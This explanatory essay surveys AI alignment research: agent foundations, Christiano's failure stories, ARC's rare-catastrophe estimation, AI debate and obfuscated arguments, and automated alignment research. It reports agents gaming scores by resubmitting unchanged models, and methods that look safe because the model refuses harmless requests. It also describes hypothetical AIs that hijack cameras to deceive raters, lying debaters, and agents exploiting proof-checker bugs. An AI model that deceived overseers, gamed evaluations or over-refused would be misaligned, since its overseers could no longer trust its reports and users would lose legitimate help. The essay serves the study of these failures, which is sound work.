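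Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) before he co-founded the research organisation Resolution in 2026. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, he said that AI's behaviour could change very suddenly once it passes human ability, because people would no longer understand the work they were rewarding. All the evidence that current models behave tolerably comes from before that point. He compares the problem to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength, where the program learns tricks that beat this opponent but then loses badly to a better one. He also recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without racism, but readily produced racist poems when the team taught it to write poetry as well.

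Both examples come from experiments, and Sparrow was much weaker than today's models. Better models may also be better at applying a lesson from one setting to another. Irving thinks this is plausible but doesn't want to rely on it. So whether a sudden change is coming is partly an empirical question, but the decisive experiment would be to build the system. Without building it, researchers can study the best models available, design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later, or write a mathematical model of the future system and work out what would happen in it. Theorists do the last of these, though they disagree about what the mathematics should describe.

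### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agency, goals and optimisation are, meant to apply to any sufficiently capable agent. One of its standard arguments concerns an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap its drink for one it likes better. If it starts with juice, it pays to swap the juice for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for juice, and ends up with juice again, three pence poorer. An agent can avoid being exploited in this way only if its preferences don't run in a circle. With a few further conditions, one can prove that such an agent, whether a person, a company or a neural network, acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single quantity, called its utility.

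In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends doing this work without experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and says he has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks they would be too dangerous to build just to study them. He also thinks existing models don't display what he wants to understand. He argues that scientists ordinarily observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out which phenomena will follow.

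Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what a computing machine could and couldn't do, and Altair doubts that experiments helped him. Theorists also learned much about quantum computers before anyone had built one. Altair doesn't think pure thought is enough. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered any of this, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have pointed him towards the right concepts. But he believes that today's researchers have already seen enough of agents to theorize about them.

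In a comment under Altair's essay, a reader from outside the field objects that experiments are how people find out whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. Most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and the famous exceptions make the odds look better than they are. Theorists don't have to wait for superintelligence to test their ideas, because humans are intelligent and fairly agent-like, and anyone can test current models cheaply. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first very powerful AI, which may be just as untidy inside. The commenter also wants to know which parts of human or machine thinking resemble an ideal agent and which don't. The argument about tea and coffee can't answer that, because it describes agents that nobody can exploit but doesn't establish that training will produce one.

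The commenter also suspects that computation was unusually easy to define. The comment quotes Richard Ngo, who draws a similar contrast between the movements of planets, which follow simple equations, and the success of start-ups, which doesn't. People who study start-ups learn more from trial and observation than from elegant formulas. Nobody yet knows whether agency is more like planetary motion or start-up success.

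Another reader replied by listing ideas that began in thought rather than experiment, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory and Turing's machines. This reader added that most experiments are forgotten too, so a high failure rate alone can't rule out theory. The first commenter answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test and correct them, and that a researcher who can't imagine a relevant experiment can't discover that a theory is wrong.

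The hardest objection for Altair to answer is that a proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions fit the world. People accepted Turing's definition of computation partly because other mathematicians' very different definitions proved equivalent to it, and partly because machines built on it worked. Agent foundations has no such agreement yet, and Altair says that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

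A few theorists do make predictions that others can check. One expected language models to imitate an ideal predictor reasonably well with no extra training, and apparently they do. An ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced its data and favours the short ones. But the same theorist calls the connection loose, and it concerns how models predict, whereas the safety argument depends on their goals. MIRI, where much of agent foundations began, now calls for an aggressive policy response, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Problem*.

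### Christiano's worst-case method

Paul Christiano's theoretical work starts from training methods rather than agency. He wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out. It has to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI deliberately deceives people and resists correction. For each method he proposes, he tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. The story doesn't have to be likely. If it is consistent with everything he knows about the world, he rejects the method and looks for another. He also rejects a method if it makes the AI much less useful than an unsafe competitor, since developers would then have a strong reason not to use it.

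In 2021 he illustrated this with a series of proposals, each meant to repair the one before.

- **Human ratings.** An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans that they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras in a way they can't see, and shows them a pleasant fiction.
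- **AI assistants.** Other AI systems point out what the raters have missed. But the first AI found its picture of the world through an enormous search, and nobody may be able to break that search into pieces that an assistant could explain. Whatever happens off camera stays hidden.
- **Understandable models.** Developers look only for pictures of the world that people can understand with help. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts the videos by simulating atoms, from which people could learn nothing about the things they care about.

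The last story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. A weaker version, in which the AI's concepts are simpler than atoms but still alien to people, was still possible, so Christiano went back to looking for a better method. He therefore gets some feedback from the stories, even though he collects no data.

The method is fast, because one good story can rule out a proposal that would take months to test. It also doesn't require correctly forecasting what future AI will look like. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that no story can rule out at 25–50%. He also thought there might be an even chance that theory would produce no big insight and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to pursue theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

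The weakness is that two careful people can disagree about whether a story is "plausible", because the word has no exact definition. Christiano replies that cryptography began in a similar way. Researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into definitions.

### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe nobody has seen

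The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has turned part of this worry into a mathematical problem. He returned as executive director in 2026 to work on it, as he announced in *Returning to ARC*. Let *M* be a model, *D* the range of inputs it will meet, and *C* a detector that gives 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The chance of catastrophe is the average

E[*C*(*M*(*x*))], with *x* drawn at random from *D*.

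Random testing is a very slow way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe when catastrophes are rare. After *n* tests without one, we can conclude only that the probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that someone who understands the model's structure could do far better.

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when ten conditions hold at once, each condition holds on one input in ten, and the conditions are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then (1/10)¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A tester who sees only outputs would need about 30 billion tests without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. Someone who can see the ten conditions inside the model can estimate how often each one holds from a few thousand inputs and multiply the rates. But this method relies on the conditions being independent.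 If the same inputs trigger all ten, the true rate is one in ten.

ARC therefore wants explanations of a network that take such connections into account, which it calls heuristic explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents the idea as a combination of interpretability and formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification. A heuristic explanation would describe mathematically how a network works, but it wouldn't have to be a complete proof.

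ARC has results on the estimation problem, though not yet for the models that worry people. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods using a network's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does. His team then moved to simpler networks and a bolder conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method based on the network's structure can do at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the conjecture in one case. It shows by both proof and experiment that a method using no samples is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, a basic kind of neural network) with random weights. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on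 its algorithms.

Random networks contain none of the structure that would make a trained model dangerous. ARC also needs a reliable detector, *C*, which is a separate problem. Still, the conjecture partly answers the complaint that theory makes no testable predictions, because it would fail if someone found a quantity that sampling estimates well and no structural method can estimate as accurately. ARC is inviting outsiders to compete on the same problem.

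### Debate

Debate is a proposal for letting a weak judge supervise much stronger AI systems. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each system only for winning.

Suppose the question is what eight numbers, 4, 9, 2, 7, 5, 8, 1 and 6, add up to, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. Bob says 42, which is correct. Alice says 45.

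1. Alice has to say what each half adds up to. She gives 22 for the first four numbers and 23 for the last four. Bob disputes the 23.
2. She divides the disputed half into 13, for the 5 and the 8, and 10, for the 1 and the 6. Bob disputes the 10.
3. She divides the 10 into 1 and 9. Bob disputes the 9.

The judge looks at the last number, sees a 6 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put her lie in a different part, but her parts have to add up to her total, so at every stage at least one of them is false. If she had told the truth, every part would have been true and Bob would have had no error to find. Each round halves the numbers in dispute, so *n* numbers take log₂ *n* rounds, and a million numbers take about 20. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number.

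#### The theorem and its assumptions

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A computer can solve problems in the class P in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. For problems in NP, it can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time given the right evidence. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

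Now let the judge be a polynomial-time procedure, *H*, that reads a question *q* and the debate and returns 1 if Alice wins. Alone, such a judge can solve problems in P. With one adviser who offers evidence, the judge can reach NP. With two debaters, Alice wins under perfect play exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts her case. Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. In principle, then, a judge can supervise answers far beyond what it could work out or even check alone.

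The theorem, which Irving and colleagues call an analogy, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. They say debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test in any particular setting. One of their worries is that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

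A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one false step, and the judge checks only that step. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can do the computation, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. This is encouraging for anyone who has to pay human judges, but the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters.

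#### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people revealed a serious problem that the assumption of unlimited power hides. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Each time she found a way for a liar to win, she changed the rules to prevent it, until she found one she couldn't prevent. The liar would make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but had no answer if the liar asked where it was.

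Suppose *x* is the product of two large, secret primes. A quick test shows that *x* isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has smaller factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob would have to factor *x* to find out which, and some widely used encryption is secure only because nobody knows how to do that efficiently. Alice used the same procedure with the sum of eight numbers, but Bob could add up each half of that sum himself, whereas here he can only guess and will usually be wrong.

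One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every possible criticism in advance. This protects Bob but gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read an argument that long.

#### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. If she has the direction right, her reward is proportional to Bob's error.

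Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, splits a false claim into ten parts. One part is false, but neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten as well, his error shrinks to about one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

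The new rules create the opposite danger, because Bob could defeat a sound argument by doubting every part of it. The theorem protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of *q* steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is *q*, and the method loses the efficiency that made it attractive. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than long deductions that a single error can overturn.

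If the debate has *d* levels, an honest Alice who can answer every part of a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to

*P*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly and *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Developers could therefore look at the payoffs to see whether training had made her honest. But the differences may be small. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the honest payoff could be as low as 1/256. Bob's work grows with 1/*η*² and rises exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so a margin fine enough to detect dishonesty could be expensive.

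Under these rules, a dishonest Alice can no longer win on average by hiding a flaw that nobody can find. But an honest Alice whose only good argument is unstable will still lose, because the rules can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety. In 2026, however, Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that any method in which AI systems help to supervise themselves could run into them.

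An early version of the paper also had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the version dated July 2026 includes the correction. This partly answers the complaint that theorists get too little feedback, since people do check proofs. But checking would not have uncovered obfuscation, because no step in the 2018 proof was wrong. The problem appeared only when Barnes had real people play the game. Experiments with today's models can't yet replace hers. Debates between language models have improved judges' accuracy on some standard tests, but Irving says the models' reasoning breaks down after a few turns, while people can argue for hours.

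### Systems that are safe by design

Even if the rules of debate were perfect, a neural network might not learn to play honestly. Researchers might be able to find out whether it would by using learning theory, the mathematics of what a system learns from its data. Irving founded Resolution with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, a research group that applies learning theory to alignment. Resolution is looking for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't aim to produce one for neural networks. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change real training to resemble those assumptions as closely as possible.

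One objection to theory is that a theorem guarantees nothing when its assumptions are false. Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will concern toy cases and that even a formal proof would leave room for further tests, but argues that theory and experiment together give researchers two different ways to catch false progress. Others expect the mathematics to move closer to real networks. The 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests that such a theory, which is still a forecast, could help interpretability researchers state and test assumptions they now leave unstated. It could also explain why a network's internal mechanisms form.

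Guaranteed-safe AI is a more ambitious idea, which is to build a system that can act only when there is strong mathematical evidence that the action is safe. Usually, developers write a model of the world and a specification of what counts as harm, and a verifier checks each plan against both. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, pursues a related programme. Its founders, who include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, want designers to specify safety properties in advance, and they take encryption as their model. They say that encryption schemes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security precisely and invented schemes that met the definition under explicit assumptions. Many of those schemes have withstood decades of attack.

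The comparison works better for some parts of an AI system than for others. A cryptographer can say fairly briefly what an eavesdropper must not learn. A programmer might similarly prove that the software around the bank's loan agent never sends one applicant's records to another. Specifying what would make a refusal unfair is much harder, and a verifier can only check what somebody has specified. Irving (2025) describes two more modest uses for formal verification: hardening the software that safety measures depend on and checking the proofs of theoretical safety results.

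Safer designs also need users. Programmers who split from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars to security failures, built a rival designed for formal proofs. The rival didn't overtake Ethereum, though that may be due more to Ethereum's head start than to general indifference to proof.

### The record by 2026

Much of the recent funding for this work has come through AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. One of its aims was to bring in experts in complexity theory, learning theory and software verification who had never worked on safety. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and its fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

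The 60 chosen projects include several kinds of theory. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. These are descriptions of planned work, but ARC's work on random networks, which the project also helped to fund, is a finished result.

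AISI initially expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, according to *Our priority research areas*. It later said on *The Alignment Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Theorists have produced a precise account of what debate could achieve, a partial defence against its best-known weakness, and a way to estimate averages in untrained networks without sampling. None of this is enough to certify a commercial model. Irving says that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods such as debate would reliably supervise an AI with a collection of superhuman rules of thumb. He says the large companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, and he concedes that they may be right. Resolution wants to find out within a few years, and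 it is counting on AI systems to write many of the proofs.

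## Does AI that does research favour experiment or theory?

AI systems now do a growing share of research, including running experiments and writing proofs. This bears on the dispute between experimenters and theorists because automation makes it easy to produce many attempts, which are useful only if someone can pick out the good ones. If a bank wants its loan agent to stop closing files unread, an AI system could try two hundred ways of retraining it over a weekend, and a script that counts the files closed unread would find the best. If the bank wants to know whether the agent would be safe with ten times its present authority, an AI system could write two hundred memos on the subject, but someone would still have to judge them. Automation should therefore speed up research most where results are easy to check.

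### Sorting research by how people check it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Researchers judge "number go up" work by whether an exact measure has improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. They check "normal science", a phrase he uses more loosely than Kuhn did, by experiment or, as in mathematics, by formal methods. They can't check "conceptual research" in either way, so they have to rely on thought and argument. His examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, his examples are work on the nature of agency, on dangers that nobody can test yet, and on the overall case that a system is safe.

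Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on whether people can check it, whatever kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's relativity wouldn't count, for example, because physicists could test it. This division therefore differs from the one between experiment and theory. People can check ARC's theorem about random networks but mostly can't check Altair's search for the right definition of an agent, although both are theory. Experimental work also has a conceptual part, since somebody has to decide what a result on today's model implies for the next one.

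Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can check by experiment, because experimental scientists have a good record of eventually agreeing on what is true and philosophers don't. He also expects this automated work to help with research that can't be checked by experiment. For example, researchers could test a way of supervising AI by keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Passing this test would provide some evidence that the method works before anyone relied on it for questions with no known answer.

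### Automated experiments on ten alignment failures

Anthropic has published two studies of AI agents as alignment researchers. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the agents worked on scalable oversight. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is later and broader. Their blog post about it has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower title is more accurate.

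They chose ten failures that already have public tests. Four concern honesty: sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. Two concern obeying the wrong instructions, either a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak) or a command hidden in a document the model is reading (prompt injection). The others are power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations.

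Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for the other agents to read. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

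For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A perfect score is 1 and the baseline is the untrained model's score, so a method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap between them. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is the *k*th root of the product of *k* numbers. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by mastering one test and ignoring the others.

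The scores rose for all ten failures. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had not known about. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always helped in Petri, an audit in which another AI invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The gains were often partial. On sycophancy, for instance, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap.

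#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven failures, from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was uneven because the people submitted a plan and never found out how it did, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the top score would still be about two and a half standard deviations above the true value. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities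 intact, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose the tests, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

Another of their experiments gives more evidence about whether agents need direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. But all sixty runs began with the same survey of human research, so the agents had plenty of human ideas either way. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent's method both centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly.

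Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model work on a stronger one, as developers may have to do in future. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The improved model scored 65% on the audit, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures.

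#### How far the scores can be trusted

Results depended heavily on the choice of tests. When one team of agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second. It scored −11.9% on a third, which means training had made the model worse.

The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, one method scored 48 on a combined measure of ten kinds of unsafe behaviour, more than twice the winner's 22, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. They had foreseen this and set up a check for it. Their check on general ability was less sensitive and could catch only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. In all ten main runs the winning method made the model worse at following instructions, in five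 of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Methods that ranked higher weren't always safer either. On the deception audit, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the top-ranked method did slightly better than the mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit levels off.

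The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheats became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Automated proofs

Resubmitting unchanged work would be pointless in formal mathematics, because a proof checker gives the same answer every time. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there is no version for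 people to read because the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge and Claude worked for months to find the proof, but checking it was quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written his own proof of the hypothesis in the ordinary way. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

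The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified Alpöge's proof the next day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions: whether the code compiles, whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and whether the code proves that formal statement. The last two matter because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would pass the first two checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The certificate doesn't cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge also announced.

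Checkers are programs too, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in them. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. He hasn't seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof a few months after he started. This result matters more directly for safety than the Riemann hypothesis does, because it shows that people can formally verify a tool they rely on to check an AI system's work.

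### Does cheap mathematics help safety more than capabilities?

One argument for theory, from May 2026, starts from the forecast that by early 2027 AI would be close to superhuman at any well-specified mathematical problem, but that automating the development of AI itself would take longer. For a while, people's ability to verify what models do would grow faster than the models' capabilities. Experimental methods may be enough if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, people will want guarantees, which would by then be much easier to obtain.

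The mathematical half of this forecast has held up well. The Riemann proof needed months of expert guidance, but most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The other half looks weaker, because Chen's agents did useful experimental work in the same year. A developer could also use similar agents to make models more capable, a task for which good metrics are easier to find.

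Critics replied that theory has hardly affected deep learning in twenty years. Engineers try many things and keep what works. The exception usually cited is muP, a mathematically derived way to tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. If theory did so little to build these systems, it may do equally little to make them safe. But a safety method has to work every time, and trial and error is a poor way to establish that. It suits developers who want a more capable model because they need only one success among many attempts.

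A different worry is that theory will also help with capabilities, since anyone who fully understood how networks learn could probably train them faster. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a case that offers evidence for and against this worry. Training a neural network is like walking downhill to the lowest point of a landscape. In 1983, Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster method, in which each step depends partly on earlier ones, but nobody could prove that it wouldn't keep overshooting the bottom forever. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician in Los Angeles, proved it in 2025 with help from ChatGPT, checking the model's steps himself. A few months later, he took leave from his university to work at OpenAI. AI has therefore already helped to prove a theorem about the kind of method that developers use. But engineers had trained networks with such methods for years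 without the proof, so it probably won't change what they do.

### What a proof about the loan agent would prove

Suppose the bank wants a proof that its loan agent is safe, and somebody defines "safe" to mean that an applicant's neighbourhood makes no difference. Let *D*(*x*, *n*) be the agent's decision on application *x* from neighbourhood *n*. The agent is safe if

*D*(*x*, *n*) = *D*(*x*, *n*′) for every *x*, *n* and *n*′.

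An AI system could write the proof and a checker could confirm it. But an agent that refuses everybody also meets the definition. So does one that ignores the address and looks at which branch the applicant uses, which reveals the neighbourhood almost as well. In both cases the theorem is true and the checker is right to accept it, but the checker doesn't test whether the definition captured what the bank's customers mean by safe. Researchers call this the gap between proof and specification. Experimenters have the same problem, as Chen and colleagues found when refusing more requests raised their safety scores.

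Proofs that take little effort to produce do help expose bad definitions. An AI system could search for absurd agents that satisfy a proposed definition, and it would quickly find the one that refuses everyone. The bank might then add that the agent must approve everyone who would repay. But somebody would have to say who would repay, and the bank's only evidence is its record of the people it chose to lend to. No prover can supply the missing facts or determine how many bad loans the bank should accept to treat people fairly.

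This weakens the argument that AI mathematics favours safety but doesn't refute it. Experts could agree on a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a model to be aligned, and some theorists think that most of the work is turning such questions into mathematics. AI has better prospects on narrower problems such as ARC's conjecture about sampling, which is already precise enough for an AI system to work on.

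### The judgment that remains

For now, automation helps experimenters more than theorists, because public tests exist for many alignment failures, while theorists agree on few definitions. But once theorists have a good definition, they can check results much more reliably than any test allows. In both kinds of work, people still have to choose what to measure or define, and decide what the results imply for a system that doesn't exist yet.

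Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and a colleague at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that mistakes in this remaining work could lead people to release a dangerous model, even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. They worry most about the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can measure this directly, so someone has to combine many indirect results.

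If ten studies each have an even chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that hides the flaw, all ten will miss it at least 5% of the time. One such assumption might be that personas explain how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. Chen's agents largely fit this expectation. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. When five agents working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

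Reviewers may also find an AI's research mistakes harder to spot than a human's. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Some will be errors no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other sciences have similar problems. Companies want AI to do reliable research in biology too, so they have a commercial reason to learn how to evaluate it. He grants that mistakes may do more harm in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue this more strongly. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light until experiments corrected them, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned model before anyone noticed the error.

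They suggest studying the problem by experiment. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with the help of other agents. The teams could measure the share of errors missed, and automated researchers could then work to reduce it. However, planted errors may be easier to find than those an agent makes unknowingly.

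## Does safety depend more on technical methods or on governance?

A correct safety assessment prevents harm only if the people who control the model act on it. Suppose researchers find a method that makes the bank's loan agent read every file, but the retrained agent handles a third fewer applications a day. The bank may reject the method, especially if its competitors have. A regulator could require every bank to adopt it, but only after researchers have found it.

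A legislature can forbid developers to train more capable models until somebody invents a test for hidden aims. Some people conclude that technical work comes first because rules cannot require a method that doesn't exist, but this reasoning applies only to rules on how to build a system, not to rules against building one.

Other people think governance matters more, because a method is useless if competing developers don't adopt it. Paul Christiano accepted part of this argument when he rejected any method that would make an AI much less useful than an unsafe competitor. Getting every developer to adopt a method is harder when there are more of them. Suppose safety requires every company able to build a dangerous system to adopt the method, and each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them adopt it is 59% (0.9⁵) with five companies and 12% (0.9²⁰)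 with twenty.

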